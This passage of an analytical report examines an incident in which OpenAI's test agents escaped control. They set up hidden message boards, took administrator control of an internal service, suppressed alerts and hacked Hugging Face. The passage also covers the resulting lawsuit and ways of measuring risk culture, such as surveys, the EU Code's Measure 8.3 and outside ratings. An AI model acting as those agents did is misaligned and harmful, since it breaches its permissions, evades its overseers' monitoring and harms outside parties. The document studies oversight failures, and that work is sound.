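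| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government about the access in June |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew its source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's own alert exposed what the agents were doing. OpenAI linked them to Hugging Face only when the two companies compared the stolen credentials each had found, a week after the attack had ended.

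### What each line of defence knew

OpenAI does not sort its staff into the three lines of defence in these documents, so assigning them takes some judgement. The researchers who trained the models and ran the hacking tests belong in the first line. They had deliberately switched off some safeguards so that the tests could measure the most a model could do. That is a reasonable way to measure a dangerous ability, but it leaves the isolated environment and the monitoring to prevent harm.

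OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Two employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring of tests, according to the House Democrats' letter to Altman, but neither of OpenAI's documents mentions this.

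The sighting in late May is harder to interpret because OpenAI does not identify the team that saw the agent misbehave, or say whom it told or what they replied. The team may have reported the problem to managers who did nothing, or it may have treated the behaviour as a curiosity and carried on. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the report does not establish when those researchers found out.

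Security staff were the closest thing to a second line in this case, because they watch the research systems but don't run the experiments. They traced the alert on 27 June to the hacking test and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the same service, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained an administrator's control over it. They took the service offline, cut off the agents' access and rebuilt the service.

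OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" on 5 July to the leaders in charge of incident response. On-call staff had identified a message board eight days earlier, but that information had not reached those leaders. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' messages, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

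The record contains little about the rest of the second line. OpenAI mentions its Safety Advisory Group only as a reviewer of the investigation and the repairs. It does not say whether the group knew about the warnings in May, June and early July, or whether anyone had asked the group if these tests were safe to run. The same passage also lists the board's Safety and Security Committee as a reviewer after the fact. Neither document mentions internal audit.

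The kind of model involved may help explain why these bodies were absent. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. A review held only before public release would not have covered the research model. OpenAI has since extended formal approval to earlier stages, as it described in its November post.

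### Who could have stopped the tests

On 27 June the on-call staff gave advice, which suggests that the decision belonged to somebody else. OpenAI does not name that person or describe what would have justified a stop. On 5 July the responders shut down a service that the tests relied on, so they had the practical means to interrupt testing. But OpenAI does not record who approved the restart two days later, what evidence that person saw or whether anyone objected.

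In August the company promised to clarify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. The promise suggests that this was unclear in June, at least to the people on duty.

Wijk and colleagues could not fill these gaps. OpenAI limited their inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May. The agreed terms also left out how well the safeguards worked, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The three investigators spent six days on site and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them. They established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, but their task did not include finding out which managers had known what.

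OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators also acknowledge pressure on their judgement, since a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing this pressure. In late July, just before its researchers first visited OpenAI, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which it thought could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. An inquiry into oversight would need to examine the staff's messages as well as the models' behaviour. The commission on the Challenger accident found out which officials had heard the engineers' objections. No independent inquiry has published an equivalent account of OpenAI's decisions on 27 June and 7 July.

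### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the research model that had led the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. These pauses delayed research at a company in a close race, so they are better evidence than any statement of regret that executives took the attack seriously. They do not show that the executives would have paused before an attack.

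The new rules for responding to alerts may matter more in the long run. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, so uncertainty is now a reason to stop. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it, much as NASA launched Challenger because the engineers could not prove that the launch was unsafe.

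The rule depends on alerts that agents cannot switch off. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The rule also depends on reasoning that a monitor can read. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that month had objected to designs that could make this reasoning less readable.

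People can also fail to follow the rule. A responder who pauses an expensive training run at night will have to justify the pause to the run's owners, so she may be tempted to decide quickly that the alert is false. OpenAI does not assign an auditor in either document to check how often staff pause runs when they should. An internal auditor could do this with fairly little work by sampling alerts and comparing the time of each page with the time of the pause.

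### The delay in telling Australia

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection, but it took longer to tell the Australian government about a separate incident. According to International Business Times UK's account of California's complaint, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The case involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of the access in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, at least ten days later and possibly more than a month.

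OpenAI took about two months to find out about the incident, which points to weak detection. A software flaw does not explain its further delay in raising the alarm. OpenAI may have wanted to confirm what the agents had taken first, but a preliminary warning lets a government start protecting people's records while the company is still checking. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that on 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

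### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls on 16 November. Mint describes the case as the first a state has brought specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. A coalition of 15 states has separately demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

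According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Poor equipment could explain why signs were missed, but "ignored" implies that people at the company saw them.

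The state claims that OpenAI broke the law on unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. It also claims that OpenAI's testing created a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a whole community. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court may count differently, but orders that changed how the company tests its models would probably matter much more.

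OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. A high count can result from poor control or from a thorough search of the company's records. Bonta's office argues that nobody yet knows the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times.

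The state and the company also disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In its technical report, OpenAI says it discovered the attack through its own alert on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet tested the state's allegations or the company's defence.

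### Is it an industry-wide problem?

Other developers' experience partly supports Pusateri. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents nine days after OpenAI's admission, and on 31 August it published an account of its oversight failures and of the staff it had reassigned. Google and Meta have had cases too. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. Agents that exceed their permissions are therefore not peculiar to OpenAI's models.

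But the reply does not answer the charge about culture. Companies racing to release similar products may all cut the same corners, and a common practice can still be careless. After the LIBOR scandal, a bank could not excuse itself by pointing out that other banks had also submitted false figures. The comparison with Anthropic also concerns what the agents did and how the companies responded afterwards, not whether Anthropic's executives had rejected a warning like the one OpenAI's executives reportedly did.

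### Culture or engineering?

In an engineering failure, people would have prevented the harm with better tools or more knowledge, whereas in a failure of culture they had the knowledge and means to act but their incentives or habits led them not to. Some of what went wrong at OpenAI was fairly clearly an engineering failure. The agents found software flaws that neither OpenAI nor the supplier knew about. The test was also badly designed, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks and some of these may have been impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training its models to stop and report when a task is broken.

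The human decisions could belong in either group, and it would take internal records to tell which.

| Event | If engineering was at fault | If culture was at fault | Records that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring of reasoning on the tests | OpenAI had not yet adapted the software to them | Executives knew of the gap and preferred speed | The employees' warning and the reply |
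| Nothing came of the sighting in May | Staff had no clear way to report a misbehaving model | The team expected no thanks for raising it, or managers brushed it aside | The team's messages and any answers |
| The test continued after 27 June | The alert looked like normal behaviour in a hacking test | Staff thought that stopping a test would count against them | Notes of the advice and the reasons for it |
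| Tests resumed on 7 July | Responders believed that the repair was complete | A launch date cut the investigation short | The approval and the schedule at the time |

The first row is the strongest evidence of a cultural failure. If the letter to Altman is accurate, executives were specifically warned about the missing protection, could have acted, and gave the schedule as their reason for not doing so. Better tools would not have changed that decision. But the account reached the public through a newspaper and a group of politicians, and the executives may have had reasons that neither reported.

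The advice of 27 June looks more like an honest mistake. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, so suspicious activity inside the research systems may not have seemed alarming. The restart is more troubling because staff knew by then that agents had taken over an internal service, and OpenAI allowed only two days to work out what this meant. OpenAI seems undecided about how much blame to accept. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the shorter account, published the same day, that they "should have".

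The number of missed warnings may suggest a bad culture, but it does not establish one. Suppose that a well-run company halts its tests after half of such warnings, and a badly run one after a tenth. The chance of carrying on after three warnings in a row is then about 13% at the first company (0.5³) and 73% at the second (0.9³), so the record from May to July would be nearly six times as likely at the badly run company. But the halting rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the three decisions were independent, although staff who had seen one warning pass without harm may have worried less about the next. It also leaves out any occasions when somebody at OpenAI stopped a test in time, because such cases seldom lead to a public report. And a company can be badly run because of poor tools as well as poor habits.

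The records listed in the table would be much better evidence, but OpenAI has published almost none of them. Bonta's lawsuit may reveal some of them, since each side can demand documents from the other before a trial.

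## Measuring whether a risk culture exists

A lawsuit can uncover what staff knew and how their managers replied, but only after something has gone wrong. A board needs similar evidence while it can still prevent an accident. It cannot observe a risk culture directly, so it has to infer it from what staff tell it and how they have behaved.

### Surveys, interviews and records

An anonymous survey is the cheapest method. Everyone answers the same questions, such as whether they would feel able to object to a release, so the company can compare answers across teams and years. The results can show that testers are reluctant to object, but they rarely show why, and some staff will doubt that the survey is anonymous.

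Interviews can supply the reasons behind survey answers. A good interviewer asks more about events than opinions, such as when a tester last thought a test was too short and what they did about it. The interviewer then asks the tester's manager about the same test. If the tester remembers raising a serious concern and the manager remembers a passing remark, the company has learned something a survey would not have revealed. But interviews are slow, and staff will be candid only with somebody who has no influence over their careers.

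Records show what people did, whatever they say about it. Four measures are especially useful:

- *concerns raised and resolved*, including how many changed a decision and how long the oldest has been open;
- *releases delayed*, with the length of each delay and who asked for it;
- *exceptions granted*, meaning permissions to skip a rule, alongside the requests that somebody refused;
- *time to escalation*, from the moment an employee notices a problem to the moment somebody with the power to stop the activity hears of it.

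Each measure is ambiguous by itself. Two years without a delayed release may mean that the models were sound or that the reviewers had no influence. The measures are more informative together. If exceptions increase while reported concerns fall, for example, staff may have given up objecting.

The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for the last stage of escalation, reporting to the authorities. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute normally allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company can meet the deadline even if the news took weeks to reach its managers. A company should also measure these internal delays, such as the delay before OpenAI's incident leaders learned of the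 agents' message board. It can collect more data by including near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not.

### The seven indicators in Measure 8.3

Measure 8.3 of the Code commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. They must also take steps to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The measure gives seven examples of indicators, several of which resemble the FSB's indicators for banks. It does not specify what evidence would show that each indicator is met, so the evidence in the table is a suggestion.

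| Indicator in Measure 8.3 | Evidence that would satisfy it | Evidence that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | Staff can describe the rules that apply to their own work, and leaders have accepted delays because of them | An email to all staff about the importance of safety |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Dated objections with replies, some of which changed a decision | A policy that anyone may object |
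| Incentives and independence encourage unbiased assessment | Pay records that show no reward for meeting a launch date, and assessments that reached unwelcome conclusions | A separate box on the organisation chart |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | A high response rate, results for each large enough team, and questions that test knowledge | A company-wide average |
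| Staff use the reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | A log of replies and outcomes, with a sample that an auditor has traced from start to finish | The number of reports |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | Dated notices and a published policy | A document that staff see once, when they join |
| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities | An outsider's comparison of the later pay, ratings and departures of known whistleblowers with those of similar colleagues | The absence of lawsuits |

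The sixth indicator is the easiest to satisfy because it requires only a document and a date. The seventh is the hardest because a company would have to prove that something did not happen. It covers subtle penalties such as negative evaluations, but only for people who go to the authorities, so, like SB 53, it does not cover what a researcher tells an outside evaluator such as METR.

Measure 8.3 lists the seven as examples joined by "and/or", so a signatory need not show all of them. It also sets no pass mark for the survey. A company in which 60% of staff feel comfortable raising concerns could claim success, and nothing in the measure would clearly contradict it. Unlike Measure 8.1, which covers the division of responsibilities, Measure 8.3 doesn't describe an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient.

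Measure 8.3 does not require a company to publish its survey results. But signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and give the AI Office this information on request. The office could therefore compare favourable survey results with how the company handled recent objections.

### What surveys of safety climate predict

Physically hazardous industries have used such surveys for decades. The surveys measure safety climate, the staff's shared view of how much safety counts compared with other goals. *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* dates the concept to 1980 and explains why it might affect behaviour. Employees work out what their employer rewards, and if output seems to matter more than safety, they put output first.

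The psychologist Dov Zohar developed the first questionnaire. According to *A Model for Promoting Occupational Safety and Health in Taiwan’s Hospitals*, its topics included managers' attitudes to safety, the effect of the required pace of work, the status of the safety officer, and whether working safely helped or harmed a person's chances of promotion. These topics are easy to adapt for an AI company, whose survey could ask whether staff cut tests short to meet the launch date, whether people return the risk officer's calls, and whether anyone who delayed a release has since been promoted.

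*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of dozens of studies. Groups of workers with a better safety climate had fewer accidents or injuries, with a correlation of about −0.39. For individuals' own perceptions of the climate, the correlation was only about −0.14. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in accidents that goes with climate, roughly 15% for groups and 2% for individuals. A team's shared view is therefore a useful but far from decisive predictor of accidents, and one employee's opinion predicts little. *Relationships among Safety Climate, Safety Behavior, and Safety Outcomes* notes that some studies find no relationship between climate and safe behaviour.

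A poor safety climate may cause accidents, or accidents may make staff think less of their employer. Many studies cannot distinguish these explanations because they survey people only once, as Min, Jang and colleagues (2024) did with Korean workers in *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that measured climate before the injuries from studies that measured it afterwards. Climate and injuries each predicted the other, but injuries were the better predictor. Climate surveys partly measure the memory of past accidents.

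The same analysis has lessons for survey design. Staff's belief that management was committed to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other aspect of climate. The link was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, which suggests that a survey goes out of date and needs repeating. Questionnaires that also covered topics other than climate made the link look stronger than it was.

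An AI company should therefore be careful about when it runs a survey. At OpenAI, a survey in August 2026 would partly have measured how staff felt about the attack on Hugging Face. To find out whether climate predicts trouble, the company would have to survey its teams regularly and compare each team's score with what happened in the following months. Even then, the comparison with factories is imperfect, because factory workers who ignore a safety rule may injure themselves, while a careless model release mostly harms people outside the company. The company also lacks data on the worst harms, so it could test its survey only against lesser failures.

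### When more reports are good news

Staff in a poor climate may also hide accidents, which makes the climate look safer than it is. Amy Edmondson came across this problem in a study of medication errors in eight hospital units, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). Teams with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates, although she had expected the best-led teams to make the fewest errors.

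Edmondson suspected that these teams were more willing to discuss their mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates or the survey scores, visited the units and ranked them by how open they were. His ranking closely matched the recorded error rates. Nurses in the most open units treated errors as a normal subject of conversation, while those in the least open units expected blame and kept quiet.

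Eight units are a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them. The study does show that a count of reports depends on both the number of problems and people's willingness to report them, so a manager who rewards a team for having few reports may be rewarding it for not reporting problems.

Rank also affects people's willingness to speak up. Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff at 23 neonatal intensive care units for *Making It Safe* (2006). Doctors generally felt safer speaking up than nurses, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. Rank made less difference where leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions. At an AI company, contractors who label data or run tests may, like the therapists, feel less safe speaking up than higher-ranked staff.

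An auditor can separate the two parts of the count with a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose that one team reports ten problems in a year and another reports 24. The auditor reads a random sample of each team's test logs until she has found ten problems, then checks how many of them the team had already reported. In the first team it is two of the ten, and in the second it is eight. The estimated number of problems is

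reports ÷ share of the auditor's problems already reported,

which gives 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 for the first team and 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 for the second. The team with more than twice as many reports probably has fewer problems. With samples of ten the estimates are rough. They will also be too low if the auditor and the staff both notice the same obvious problems and miss the same subtle ones.

### A survey of 200 staff

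A company-wide survey result can hide a low score in the team that matters most. Suppose 150 of an AI developer's 200 staff (75%) say they feel able to object to an unsafe decision. Only eight of the 20 people who run training (40%) might say so, compared with 142 of the other 180 (79%).

| Group | Staff | Feel able to object | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run training | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 180 | 142 | 79% |
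| Whole company | 200 | 150 | 75% |

The average gives each person equal weight, but the people who run training see dangerous behaviour first, and many of their colleagues will never see it. The training staff are only a tenth of the company, so their answers have little effect on the average. The company's score would be 81% if all 20 of them felt able to object and 71% if none did. The score can even rise while fewer of the training staff feel able to object. If their number fell from eight to four while ten more people elsewhere answered yes, the company's score would rise to 78%.

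Suppose three people see a flaw during a training run. If they were random employees, the chance that none of them felt able to object would be about 1.5%. Because they belong to the training team, the chance is about 19%, nearly 13 times as high.

Publishing survey results for every team can expose individuals' answers. Suppose the training staff consist of 16 researchers and four engineers who keep the computers running. The company reports that eight of the 20 feel able to object, and so do eight of the 16 researchers. Anyone, including the engineers' manager, can subtract one result from the other and learn that all four engineers answered no. Next year the engineers may answer yes to protect themselves, and the results would then improve even if they still felt unable to object.

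A company can set a minimum group size, such as ten, below which it publishes no results. It also has to check that nobody can work out a hidden result by subtraction. An outside firm can hold the raw answers and tell the board that a small team has a problem without giving managers the figures.

Randomised response gives staff more protection. Each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer "no, I don't feel able to object", whatever the truth. If it lands tails, they answer honestly. A "no" therefore doesn't show whether that person feels able to object. Among the 20 training staff, the 12 who feel unable to object would always answer no, and about half of the other eight would answer yes. The analyst doubles those four yeses to estimate that eight people feel able to object. With so few people, chance would typically move the estimate by about three in either direction,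 so the method works better for large groups.

Missing answers can also distort the result, because the most worried people may be the least likely to respond. If only 15 of the 20 had replied and nine had said yes, the company might report 60%. The true share could be anything from 45% to 70%, depending on how the other five would have answered.

None of this helps a company of 12, which would do better to have an outside reviewer or director interview everyone and look through the record of objections.

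### How outsiders rate the developers

Outsiders have much less evidence. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine developers from A to F in six categories, using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Each expert graded only some categories and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. The governance and accountability category covers company structure, whistleblowing policies, and whether staff seem able to report safety concerns without fear.

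SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, uses a narrower method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from practice in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores reflected only what each company had committed to in its framework, and a firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". The criteria for risk culture covered tone from the top, awareness of risk and whether staff can speak up.

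| Company | Future of Life Institute: governance and accountability | SaferAI: risk governance | SaferAI: risk culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 49% | 50% |
| OpenAI | C | 35% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 11% | 10% or less |
| Meta | D+ | 15% | 10% or less |
| xAI | F | 16% | 50% |

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second on governance, but they rank the other three companies in opposite orders. SaferAI's scores for those three are only five points apart, so the order means little. A company can also describe a good risk culture in its framework without having one. xAI's framework earned half marks for risk culture, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

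Conversely, a company with good habits and little paperwork will score badly, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. NVIDIA had the highest score for risk culture, 75%, because its framework described risk-aware practices as part of daily work, but the researchers did not check whether its engineers followed them. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati firm it rated, which came second on governance with 38%. The researchers disclosed this and published the reasons for every score.

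Their study is more useful as a list of missing commitments. The median score for governance was 20%, but a company that matched its best competitor on each point would have scored 75%. Seven of the 12 frameworks gave internal audit no part in managing AI risk. None committed the company to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 and SaferAI's update of its ratings that July, so they may have changed.

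The Future of Life Institute can assess what companies do as well as what they promise. It considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. This kind of evidence usually becomes public only when a dispute does, so a company that succeeds in silencing its critics may look better than one that tries and fails. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators, in a different category, is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe.

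Its reviewers used evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C for governance does not reflect the attack on Hugging Face or the two employees' earlier warning, which became public only afterwards. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and that its approach "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

Neither organisation surveyed staff. The Future of Life Institute sent its questionnaire to the companies themselves, and xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition cannot replace a staff survey, because only people who agreed with it had reason to sign. An independent body could put the same anonymous questions to staff at every developer and confidentially give each board the results for its most sensitive teams. It would need the companies' help to reach everyone, and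 a company would have less reason to help the more it had to hide.
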